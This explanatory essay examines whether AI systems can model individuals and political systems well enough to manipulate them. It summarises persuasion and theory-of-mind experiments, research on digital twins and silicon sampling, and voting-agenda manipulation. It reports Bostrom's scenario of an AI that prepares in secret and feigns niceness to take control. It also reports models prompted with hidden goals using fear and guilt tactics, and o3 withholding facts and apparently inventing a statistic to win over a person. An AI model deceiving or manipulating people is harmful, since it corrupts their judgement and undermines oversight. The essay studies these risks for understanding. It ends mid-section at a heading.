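# Can an AI understand people and politics well enough to manipulate them, and could we tell that understanding from benevolence?

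## What do understanding, persuading, manipulating and caring mean here?

An insurance adviser learns that a client's father died young and in debt, and that she is afraid of leaving her own children in the same position. The adviser can use this knowledge to explain how likely an early death is at her age, what a policy would pay, and which extras she could do without. The adviser can also use it to sell her a policy she does not need, by bringing up her father's last year whenever she hesitates over the premium. In both conversations she feels understood and may sign. The two may look the same to her, and much of the adviser's wording may be identical.

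Large language models now hold conversations of this kind. Developers train these AI systems on large amounts of text, first to continue it and then to hold conversations and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts, almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in their daily lives. Such wide use raises two questions. Can these systems predict how people think, and how their institutions decide, well enough to steer them? And if they are helpful as well as perceptive, could anyone tell whether they help out of benevolence?

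The worry about AI manipulation predates today's systems. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered which abilities would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists six: amplifying its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Social manipulation would help the AI escape human control, win support and get people to act as it preferred. Bostrom counted an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. The AI would not need all six at the start, because one that was good at AI research could build social skills for itself. In his scenario, the AI then prepares in secret and pretends to be nice.

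The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a large gain in intelligence does not necessarily bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed to the fairly small increase in brain size that preceded human dominance, and Davis replied that an earlier, much larger increase had no such effect. Neither man was describing an existing system, and no experiment on present models tests social manipulation at the level Bostrom had in mind. Experiments can test whether a model can shift one person's opinion or choice, which is a more ordinary ability.

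### The terms

In a study of chimpanzees, Premack and Woodruff (1978) first defined theory of mind as attributing mental states to oneself and others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe such states directly, and because attributing them makes it possible to predict behaviour. The adviser has a theory of mind in this sense. Planning theory of mind is the adviser's use of a causal model of the client's mind to plan what to ask, say or do to change her beliefs or choices.

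The definition doesn't require goodwill, and one of Premack and Woodruff's own results suggests that an animal can understand what someone wants without wishing them well. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, videotapes of a man struggling to reach some bananas, then had her choose between a photograph of a successful solution and one of a failure or mishap, such as the man falling over a box. When the man was Keith, her favourite trainer, she picked the solution eight times out of eight. When he was "Bill", an acquaintance she had shown no affection for, she picked it twice out of eight. On one reading, she understood what both men wanted and wanted only Keith to get it.

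Premack and Woodruff considered that Sarah might have thought Bill less competent, but found this less likely. She also liked some of the photographs better than others, so they matched the bad outcomes for her preferences. She still chose a bad outcome for Bill in ten of twelve trials, and nine of those ten fitted the problem he was facing. They did not claim that she would have inflicted the mishap on the real man. The evidence comes from a single animal, so it is more useful as an illustration of the distinction than as proof of anything about chimpanzees.

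Persuasion is any attempt, fair or unfair, to change beliefs or behaviour by communication. Rational persuasion uses reasons and evidence that the other person can inspect and reject. A working definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses or corrupts a person's reasoning, though philosophers dispute this and some put trickery or pressure at its centre instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its 2026 revision, opens with ten tactics for changing the mind of someone who has not responded to reasons. One is to focus her attention on something she fears about an option and heighten the fear until she gives way. The adviser who keeps bringing up the father is doing something very similar.

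An appeal to fear does not prove manipulation, though. The client's fear may be well founded, and naming it may be the quickest way to make her see a real risk. Another tactic on the same list is to induce an emotion that makes a choice seem more appropriate than it is, which suggests a test of whether the fear fits the facts. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on manipulative tactics in language models, puts more weight on concealment, because manipulation often hides the influencer's aims and the target may not fully realise how her judgement is changing. If so, the client's own impression is weak evidence of whether she was manipulated.

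To deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to hold a false belief. A person can do this by keeping silent or by saying something true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the example of an academic who books a hotel room as "Dr." so that the staff will take him for a wealthy physician. If the client does not end up with a false belief, the adviser has only tried to deceive her. A researcher who counts misleading messages from an AI system is therefore counting attempts at deception.

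On the traditional definition, the deceiver must also think the belief is false. Some philosophers reject this condition, using a case in which Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is. The bridge is dangerous, and on their view Michael has deceived her. The case is relevant to language models because it is unclear in what sense a model believes what it writes. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a paper on AI agents that influence other AI agents, names two skills needed to deceive well but not to persuade: working out what the target cannot check, and keeping a false story consistent.

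Steering is choosing what to say, true or false, to bring about a belief or choice the speaker has picked. The term is neutral. A teacher who leads a pupil to the right answer is steering, and so is an honest adviser who has already concluded that a client needs insurance and picks the clearest argument for it.

Benevolence is a stable disposition to promote people's good for their own sake, which persists even when doing so serves no other aim. This last condition makes benevolence hard to observe. While inspections last, an adviser who gives sound advice only because a regulator inspects the files may behave exactly like a colleague who would give it unwatched.

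### How a language model is made

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections to reduce its mistakes. After weeks or months, this produces a base model, which holds a broad store of information but is not specialised for any particular task. Post-training then rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can be based on people's preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or on success at tasks with a checkable answer, such as mathematics or code, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The developer or another company then combines the model with other software to make a usable product. This usually includes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions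 that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally does not see.

Each stage could supply knowledge of people. Much of the pre-training text is by and about people, and a model that has to continue a dialogue between a frightened client and an adviser will do better if it captures how frightened clients respond. But the text includes the words of swindlers as well as nurses, and training rewards an accurate continuation of either. Human feedback can teach the model what people like to hear, since it rewards what they approve of at the time, which may be flattery or a confident mistake. Rewards for task success teach little about people when the task is a proof, and more when it is to close a sale. In a sales task, the customer's interests count only if the developer has included them in the reward. The system prompt can give the model facts about a particular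 user and an aim that the user doesn't know about.

Training might still produce something like concern for people. But the rewards depend on outputs, and a system without that concern could in principle produce the same outputs. Whether intelligence and goals are independent in general is a separate philosophical dispute.

### How to read a persuasion experiment

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study close to the adviser's case. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, with separate tasks on finance, health and public policy. In the US version of the finance task, participants divided a hypothetical $1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one, discussed the split with the model for at least five exchanges, and then divided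 the money again. The model had instructions to push one of the funds. Afterwards participants could keep a small bonus or stake it on their chosen strategy, so the study measured behaviour as well as stated opinion.

The researchers randomly chose who talked to the model. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured, so a difference at the end comes from either the treatment or luck. The study needed a control group because people also change their answers for other reasons, such as having had time to think. The control group read cards that also favoured one fund, so the comparison measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. If they had read nothing on the subject, the model would probably have looked more persuasive.

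Many experiments ask for agreement or support on a scale from 0 to 100. In an invented example, two groups both start at an average of 40, and the control group ends at 42 while the AI group ends at 50. The AI's effect is 8 percentage points, because the AI group rose by 10 and the control group rose by 2 without it. That average could come from everyone shifting by 8 points, or from one person in ten shifting by 80 and the rest not shifting at all.

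To judge whether 8 points is a lot, researchers compare it with the standard deviation, which measures how far people's answers spread around their average. They take each person's distance from the average, square it, average the squares and take the square root. If the standard deviation of the final answers is 25 points, the effect is 8 / 25 = 0.32 standard deviations, which can be compared with results from studies that used other scales. The spread also affects how much of the difference could be due to chance. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 2.2 points either way. With 50 in each group it is nearly 10, so an 8-point difference would be compatible with no effect.

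For yes-or-no outcomes, Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios. If 30 people in 100 stake their bonus in the control group, the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. If 50 in 100 do so after talking to the model, the odds are 1, and the odds ratio is 1 / 0.43, or about 2.3. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups. In this example, about 1.7 times as many people stake their bonus after talking to the model, not 2.3 times as many.

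### Capability, propensity, efficacy and intention

Public discussion of AI often confuses capability, propensity, efficacy and intention. Capability is what a system can do when directed to do it. Propensity is how often it does something under given conditions. Efficacy is how much an attempt at influence changes what people believe or do. Intention concerns the purpose of the influence. In the adviser's case, capability is whether he could frighten the client into buying, propensity is whether he does so in his ordinary work, efficacy is whether clients buy when he tries, and intention is what he does it for. The survey *Lies, damned lies, and language statistics* (2026) also distinguishes models' propensity to deceive from their capacity to persuade.

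The distinctions affect how to interpret the Google DeepMind study, which had two AI groups. In one, the prompt gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use specific manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, the prompt gave the model the hidden goal without telling it to use those techniques, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. In the public policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the model's responses contained at least one of eight manipulative techniques under the first prompt, and 8.8 per cent under the second. (Another language model did the counting, after the researchers had checked its judgements against human ones.) The first figure bears on the model's capability, and the second on its propensity when given a hidden goal, which many ordinary chatbots don't have.

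The two versions of the model differed little in efficacy. In public policy, both influenced people more than the cards did, and Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference between them, although one used manipulative techniques more than three times as often. In finance, the openly manipulative prompt did better on one of four outcome measures. The number of manipulative techniques would therefore have been a poor guide to how much the model influenced people, and measuring only that influence would have missed most of the difference in the model's methods.

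These figures don't show whether anyone intended the influence. It is also less clear whose intention matters with a language model than with a human adviser. It could be that of the company that wrote the system prompt, the developer who chose what to reward in training, the user who asked for a persuasive text, or perhaps the system itself, to whatever extent a system can have aims. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) asks whether the words "manipulation" and "deception" apply to a system's output when no human user intends the influence. If they don't apply because deception requires intention, a model acting on its own could leave someone with a harmful false belief without having deceived them. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberate, but they count techniques in the text, and an appeal to fear looks the same whether or not anyone intended to manipulate the reader.

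## How well can AI systems model an individual mind?

### Stories about false beliefs

An adviser who wants to help a client, or to exploit her, first needs some idea of what she knows and wants. Psychologists usually check whether a child can form such ideas with the false-belief test, which Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and someone else moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. A child who says "the basket" apparently understands that Sally has a false belief.

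In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that models such as GPT-3.5 passed tests of theory of mind, although nobody had trained them for it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that some took this to mean the ability had emerged as a by-product of learning language, and that others quickly disputed it. For Kosinski's 2024 paper, an assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new stories, so that the models could not have memorised the answers. GPT-4, from March 2023, solved about as many as six-year-olds do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

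Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that small changes to the stories could upset these results. In one classic story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 often still answered that the person believed it contained chocolate. Later work, which *Understanding Large Language Models* also describes, traced many such errors to the models' poor grasp of the physical world rather than to a failure to represent beliefs.

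Models from 2022 and 2023 made these errors. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that models which reason before answering do better on altered stories, but also that their reasoning sometimes identifies a story as a classic false-belief test. A model that recognises the test may give the expected answer without working it out from the story. Even a model that doesn't recognise the test can get the right answer about Sally by applying the rule "people look for things where they last saw them", without attributing any belief to her.

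A model may also identify a belief correctly but fail to use it. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, test the two steps separately. In the adviser's case, the first step would be recognising that the client doesn't know about an exclusion in the small print, and the second would be predicting that she will sign. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, got the mental state right in 99.4 per cent of stories but the behaviour right in only 28.9 per cent. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50 per cent, so the model presumably expected people to act on facts they did not have. Reminding it of the mental state raised its behaviour score to 63.2 per cent. A single overall score, which for Llama was 51.5 per cent, would have hidden the gap between the two steps. All three models in the study were small, and larger ones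 may not have the same gap.

### Persuading someone whose mind is hidden

In all these tests the model only observes. An adviser has the harder task of finding out what a client thinks and then choosing what to tell her. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, built a game that requires this. A persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or does not affect each of three things the target may like or dislike, which makes nine facts in total. The persuader knows all nine and the target knows five. The persuader wins if the target chooses the persuader's favourite proposal.

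One of their examples concerns AI policy. The proposals affect the safety of language models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them. The target wants all three to increase, so each known gain counts as +1 and each known loss as −1. The persuader wants the target to choose proposal A. The four missing facts in the table below come from the example, but the starting scores are invented to show the arithmetic.

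| What the target has learned | A | B | C | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C (in a tie it keeps its first choice) |
| Also that C makes models less safe | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Also that B speeds up development and raises trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

To win, the persuader has to disclose the first two facts and keep quiet about B. The persuader can see what the target knows and likes in the "revealed" version of the game, but has to ask in the "hidden" version.

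The target in the first experiment was a program that Moore and colleagues call a rational bot. It answers truthfully when asked about its information or preferences, but never volunteers anything. It treats every fact it is told as true, and rhetoric has no effect on it.

Luck rarely wins this game. Of the nine facts, two are necessary, two would spoil the result and five make no difference. Suppose a persuader picks six at random, with repeats allowed. The chance of avoiding both spoiling facts is (7/9)⁶, or about 0.22. If the persuader does avoid them, the chance of having picked both necessary facts is 1 − 2(6/7)⁶ + (5/7)⁶, or about 0.34. Multiplying the two gives 7.5 per cent, and no other number of picks does better. (For the first experiment the researchers used a rounder 10 per cent.)

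The AI persuader was o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. These are its success rates and those of human persuaders in all three experiments:

| Target | Knowledge and values | o3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Rational bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person with assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
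| Person with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| Person with their own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% |

In about 200 games per condition against the bot, o3 did no better than chance when it had to find out what the bot knew or liked, but about three times as well as people when it didn't have to. The conversations suggest that o3 did poorly in the hidden games because it asked fewer questions than people did and disclosed more facts. It asked an average of 4.7 questions about what the bot knew or liked and disclosed 5.3 facts, while people asked 6.1 questions and disclosed 2.5 facts. In one game, the bot disliked both faster development and higher public trust, but o3 praised a proposal for them in three messages in a row before asking whether the bot cared about either.

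In the second experiment, people replaced the bot. The researchers gave each person a set of values and a bonus for choosing the best option by those values. o3's success rate in hidden games rose from 6 to 51 per cent. Its lead over human persuaders in those games could be due to chance, because only 87 of them remained after exclusions, but its lead in the revealed games was statistically significant. Its methods hardly changed, except that it asked even fewer questions, 0.4 per hidden game.

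People gave way where the bot had not partly because they often volunteered what they wanted, so o3 didn't have to ask. They could also side with the persuader when two options looked equally good, whereas the bot always stuck with its first choice. But cooperation can't be the whole explanation. Moore and colleagues worked out what the bot would have chosen after hearing the same facts. In the hidden games, it would have agreed with the persuader only 2 per cent of the time, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. Something other than well-chosen facts must have moved the human targets.

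One dialogue about school lunches shows what that could be. The target preferred a menu with more choice, and o3 replied that the extra options would add 15 to 20 per cent in food waste and cancel out the savings. The game specifies only the direction of each effect, so o3 seems to have made the figure up. The target changed their mind. Moore and colleagues point out that people in this experiment never chose worse than the bot would have, and chose better in 19 per cent of games. But that comparison uses the official effects of each proposal, so it can't measure what people believed about food waste.

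In the third experiment, targets followed their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. It was the most realistic of the three experiments and the least precise. o3 won 17 of only 18 revealed games (94 per cent), while human persuaders won 54 per cent of theirs. The researchers had excluded more than 70 per cent of o3's completed games because the target's first choice did not match the survey answers. With those games included, o3 also leads significantly in the hidden games, so the exclusions did not create its advantage, but the exact size of that advantage is uncertain.

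### Causes and associations

Moore and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing two kinds of theory of mind. Someone with a causal theory of mind understands that beliefs and desires produce behaviour, and can work out how a person's behaviour would change if one of those beliefs or desires did. Someone with an associative theory of mind has learned which cues go with which behaviour. For example, a salesman may have noticed that clients who mention a death in the family tend to buy, without knowing why. He will do well until a client mentions a death for some other reason.

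On their account, o3's theory of mind is associative. When the target's preferences are on the screen, the persuader only has to look for facts that match them. When they are hidden, the persuader has to notice what it doesn't know, find it out and predict how revealing each fact will affect the target. People managed this in 29 per cent of games, so some of them evidently have a causal model, though they seldom used it on human targets. In the second experiment, the facts human persuaders chose would have convinced the bot no more often than o3's did.

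The researchers concede that other explanations could also fit the results. o3 might have trouble planning over several steps or keeping track of what it has learned. It might also cope badly with a partner as unhelpful as the bot, since most of the conversation in its training data is cooperative. The measurement also had some noise, because another model, GPT-4o, decided whether each message contained a question or a disclosure.

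The revealed games make the second possibility, the unhelpful partner, look fairly strong. Once o3 had the information, it was much better than people at working out what to say and what to leave out, and leaving out the right facts is the manipulative part of the game. But it failed to ask before arguing. That could reflect a deep limit on how it represents minds, or a habit that different training would remove. The hidden condition may be a better measure of o3's propensity to ask than of its capability to use the answers.

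*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that AI systems can infer what is hidden, at least in some cases. In one of the study's games, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer is a program that adapts to the player's expectations over 150 rounds. GPT-5 (August 2025) earned about as much as the human players. GPT-4.1 (April 2025) earned far less, but matched the human players when the researchers made it predict the employer's move before each choice.

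A higher score in this game does not always mean that a model understands its opponent better. The same prompting also raised the earnings of Gemini 2.0 Flash, although its predictions were worse than chance. The second game, a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of three levels of sophistication, provides more direct evidence. GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit the opponent, and outperformed people. In both games, though, the player sees the opponent's move every round, whereas Moore and colleagues' bot reveals nothing unless the persuader asks. Moore and colleagues did not test any model later than o3 on that bot.

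### Arranging what someone sees

An adviser can also shape a client's beliefs without saying anything, by choosing which documents she sees. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can plan this sort of influence. They gave each model a list of beliefs to produce in simulated characters. The model could move characters and objects between rooms, put things in containers or change their settings. Characters believed whatever they had seen and nothing else.

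Suppose Olivia has to end up in the cafeteria, believing that a laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. The solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop into the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. Harder goals involved beliefs about other people's beliefs, or combined up to three such problems so that solving one could undo another. Each of the 120 goals was set in five places, such as a hospital and a wedding reception, making 600 tasks.

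GPT-5 solved about 80 per cent of the 440 tasks that involved a false belief. The 40 human participants, who did 15 tasks each, solved about 55 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) solved 48 per cent, which was not significantly below the human rate. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved about 35 per cent. Two older and smaller models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, solved one task between them.

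GPT-5's lead over people needs some qualification. The participants were online workers who had passed two simple practice tasks. The models worked in text, but the participants used a click-and-drag display because people had done unexpectedly badly with text in a pilot. People's success rate also varied less from one setting to another than that of any model that could do the false-belief tasks at all. The logical problem is the same whether the setting is a hospital or a hotel, so a model that does better in one may be relying partly on verbal associations.

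GPT-5 and the human group did not differ significantly at producing true beliefs. Every model, like the human group, did better at producing true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues call this a positive sign for AI safety, because models may be better at honest influence than at deception. A less encouraging possibility is that producing a true belief takes little insight into minds, since it is often enough to let everyone watch, while producing a false one requires controlling what someone does not see. Claude 3 Haiku did about as well as people at producing true beliefs, yet it failed all but one of the false-belief tasks. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5, at about 8 points, so it may shrink further as models improve. The gap also reflects only what models can do on instruction, not which kind of belief they would choose to produce.

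The contrast between GPT-5's success and o3's failure against the rational bot may be partly because GPT-5 is nearly four months newer, but the tasks also differ. In Slater and colleagues' simulation, the rules state exactly how beliefs form, everyone starts in the same room, and characters go wherever the model sends them, so there are no preferences to discover. This is close to the revealed version of Moore and colleagues' game, which o3 also played better than people.

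Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a quiz about a finished story. GPT-5 failed the quiz but succeeded in the simulation on 74 false-belief tasks, and did the reverse on 62. Its quiz results were therefore a poor guide to which beliefs it could bring about.

### Predicting a particular person

Real clients have histories and tastes, and do not state their values in a list. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that they trained further on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of participants left out of the training better than psychologists' specialised models did. For each prediction, Centaur was given the participant's earlier choices in the same task. Using a general profile to predict how someone will answer a new question is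 a different problem.

To model an individual, researchers build what they call a digital twin. They give a language model a description of a real person, ask it to answer questions as that person would, and compare its answers with the person's own. The largest dataset for this work, Twin-2K-500, contains answers from 2,058 people to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. In the last of four rounds, they answered 88 of the questions a second time.

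Reported accuracy is often high. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested six models on this dataset and found accuracies between 68 and 72 per cent. The six included two models from 2026, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B. Such figures are weaker evidence that a model understands individuals than they seem. Suppose five people rate their trust in banks at 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80 out of 100. A model that has no information about any of them and predicts 70 for everyone will be off by 6 points on average, so by a common measure it is 94 per cent accurate. If the average answer to another question is 20, and the model predicts 20 for everyone, its predictions will also correlate with the real answers across questions.

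*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) removes this effect by subtracting the average answer to each question from each person's answer. In the example, the person who answered 80 has a deviation of +10, and a good twin should predict roughly that. Across four public datasets, the models' predictions accounted for 1.8 to 10.8 per cent of the variation in these deviations. In all four, predicting that each person would give the other participants' average answer was more accurate than using the language model.

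People's inconsistent answers explain only part of the twins' error. Using the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500, Ahn and colleagues estimate that 61 per cent of the variation in deviations is stable over about four weeks and the rest is noise. The twins captured 5.3 per cent of this variation, about a twelfth of what a perfect predictor could have captured.

Most of the stable part is specific to the question. A general tendency to give higher or lower answers accounts for only 6 of the 61 points. The other 55 come from differences such as liking jazz more than most people do and coriander less. A general profile helps predict these differences only if it contains something relevant to the question. In a related set of studies, GPT-4.1 (April 2025) accounted for 0.1 per cent of the variation in deviations with an empty profile, 2.2 per cent with demographic details and 4.4 per cent with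 a person's full survey record, which still left most of the variation unexplained. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better when given the full record.

Further training on human answers made the predictions for individuals worse. It did make the spread of GPT-4.1's answers look more human, which shows how a set of twins can resemble a population without resembling its members. (Predicting the population is a separate skill.)

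The profiles contained more useful information than the models extracted. A simple statistical method accounted for 9 per cent of the variation, compared with 4.4 per cent for GPT-4.1. It used the same records but could also learn from other participants' answers to the question. The models' performance depended heavily on the subject. In Twin-2K-500, they recovered about a quarter of the stable, question-specific differences on ten questions about support for policies, and almost none on 29 questions about other things. A person's politics may be easier to infer from a profile than most of what makes them unusual.

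Zhang and Ma found a similar weakness at the individual level. For most tasks, the correlation between a twin's answers and the real person's was below 0.30, and for about half it was within the range that random answers would produce. The twins were also too rational. In a vaccination scenario where roughly 45 per cent of people typically refuse, the twins from five of the models refused between 0.2 and 9.4 per cent of the time. DeepSeek V4-Flash came closest to human behaviour overall, reproducing 11 of 16 known effects, most of them biases, while the other models reproduced 5 to 7. An AI adviser that modelled its clients as being this rational would misjudge many of them.

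When Zhang and Ma asked models to predict answers to a personality questionnaire, details related to the traits being measured worked nearly as well as the complete profile, and much better than demographics alone. The best information is what a person has already said on the same subject. In Ahn and colleagues' analysis, people's own earlier answers to a question recovered 58 per cent of the stable, question-specific differences, against about 10 per cent for the language model. A chatbot that remembers months of conversation with someone about money may hold this kind of information, which the survey profiles in these studies deliberately left out. The studies did not test whether a chatbot would use it well, and whether tailoring a message to a person makes it more persuasive is a separate question.

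## How well can AI systems model political systems?

Suppose a legislature is considering the commissions that insurers pay to advisers. It can ban them (A), make advisers disclose them (B) or leave the law alone (C). An insurer trying to predict the outcome has a harder job than an adviser trying to read one client. It has to work out what each legislator wants and know the procedure, such as who can propose amendments and in what order the votes come. Some relevant facts are private, such as a promise one legislator made to another. Legislators also react to predictions. If a newspaper forecasts that the ban will fail, the ban's opponents may not bother to turn up, and it may pass.

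### The order of the votes

Imagine that only three legislators vote, and that they rank the options like this:

| Legislator | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (ban) | B (disclosure) | C (no change) |
| 2 | B (disclosure) | C (no change) | A (ban) |
| 3 | C (no change) | A (ban) | B (disclosure) |

Legislator 3 would rather keep the law as it is (C), but prefers an outright ban (A) to more paperwork (B). Legislators 1 and 3 vote for A over B, 1 and 2 vote for B over C, and 2 and 3 vote for C over A. Each legislator has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle.

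Suppose the rules put two options to a vote and then put the winner against the third. A chair who wants the ban (A) starts with B against C. B wins, and then A beats B. A chair who wants disclosure (B) starts with C against A, and one who wants no change (C) starts with A against B. The option that enters last always wins. The legislators want and believe the same things whatever the order, so an AI system that knew their rankings and controlled the agenda could decide the law without persuading or deceiving anyone.

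This reasoning assumes sincere voting, which means that legislators always vote for whichever of the two options they prefer. Legislator 2 has a reason not to. When B faces C first, sincere voting leads to the ban, which is legislator 2's last choice. If legislator 2 votes for C in the first round instead, C wins that round and then beats A. When all three legislators look ahead in this way, every result changes:

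| Order of votes | Result if everyone votes sincerely | Result if everyone looks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| B against C, then the winner against A | A | C |
| C against A, then the winner against B | B | A |
| A against B, then the winner against C | C | B |

A chair who shares legislator 1's ranking and expects sincere votes will choose the first order. But if the legislators look ahead, that order produces C, the chair's worst outcome. To get the ban from legislators who look ahead, the chair has to start with the vote between C and A. So the chair needs to know whether the legislators will vote sincerely or look ahead, as well as what they want.

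The political scientist William Riker put such manoeuvres at the centre of his account of politics. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he argued that voting results depend so heavily on procedure and strategy that nobody can read them as the will of the people. In *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986), he collected examples of what he called "heresthetic", the art of arranging a situation so that one wins without having to persuade anyone. Its methods include controlling the agenda, voting strategically and raising a new issue that splits the other side.

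One of Riker's examples is a 1956 bill that would have given US states federal money to build schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a congressman from New York, proposed an amendment to deny the money to segregated schools. Many Republicans who opposed the bill voted for his amendment. Riker thought they did so to drive away the southern Democrats whose votes the bill needed. The amendment passed, and the bill then failed.

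Gerry Mackie re-examined Riker's cases in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and argued that nearly all of them, including this one, rest on doubtful guesses about what the legislators wanted. If he is right, real voting cycles may be rare. The dispute also suggests how hard it is to model political systems, because the two scholars disagree about legislators' preferences even though the votes are on record.

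Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that choosing a better voting rule can't remove the incentive to vote strategically. Their theorem covers rules that pick a single winner from voters' rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and no single voter always gets their way, then in some situation a voter will do better by submitting a false ranking. Theorists call this manipulation, although it doesn't bypass anyone's reasoning. The theorem doesn't establish how often such situations arise. To exploit one, a voter usually needs a good idea of how the others will vote, so better predictions could make these opportunities easier to find.

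### Simulated electorates

Most of the evidence on AI concerns preferences rather than procedures. In *Out of One, Many* (2022), Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced "silicon sampling", which means using a language model in place of a sample of survey respondents. They wrote short first-person descriptions of real respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of US voters, and included details such as race, age, churchgoing, ideology and party. GPT-3, a model from 2020, then completed a sentence about how each person had voted.

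GPT-3 gave respondents an average probability of 43.2 per cent of voting for Donald Trump in 2016, and 47.7 per cent reported doing so. For 2020, which came after the end of its training data, the figures were 47.2 and 41.2 per cent. Across three elections, it matched 85 to 89 per cent of individual votes. The descriptions given to GPT-3 included each person's party, which probably explains much of its success. It matched 97 per cent of strong partisans' votes, which campaigns rarely need a model to predict. Among independents who leaned towards neither party, it matched only 53 to 62 per cent, where a coin toss would get about 50.

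Argyle and colleagues based their descriptions on real people. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* that the results get worse when a model has to invent the people. They started with census data on age, sex, race and state, and had models add more and more detail. When Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, both wrote the personas and simulated their votes, each addition moved the simulated result of the 2024 presidential election further towards the Democrats, until they won every state. On a non-political question, the more detailed personas also tended to prefer the film *La La Land* to *Transformers*.

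Simulating more people doesn't correct this sort of error. Suppose that 50 per cent of voters support a policy, but 55 per cent of a model's simulated voters do. With 1,000 simulated voters, the margin of error is about 3 points either way, so the true figure is already outside it. With 100,000, the margin shrinks to 0.3 points, but the estimate is still 5 points off. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes that standard errors computed from a synthetic sample leave out the model's bias. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) examines ANES respondents simulated by GPT-3.5, who rated various groups from 0 to 100. Intervals that should have contained the true average 85 per cent of the time contained it 3 per cent of the time.

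A simulated population can also match the real totals on every survey question without containing the same mix of people. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, treated each person's answers to 100 survey questions as a single point and measured how far real people were from the nearest simulated person. They divided this distance by the equivalent distance between real people. A score of 1 means the simulated sample covers the population about as well as another sample of real people would.

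The six models in their main test scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on a survey of values and between 1.28 and 1.37 on the ANES. A program that drew each answer separately from the real totals, ignoring which opinions go together, did better, at 1.16 and 1.25. A simple statistical model that also accounted for correlations between pairs of answers scored 1.04 and 1.09. Both had an advantage because the researchers had fitted them to the same respondents. Larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, came closer in some settings, but none beat the statistical model. The missing people could matter a great deal in politics, because coalitions often depend on voters with unusual combinations of views. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in digital twins of real individuals, which can reproduce average effects while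 revealing little about who differs from the average.

### Predicting what a message or policy will do

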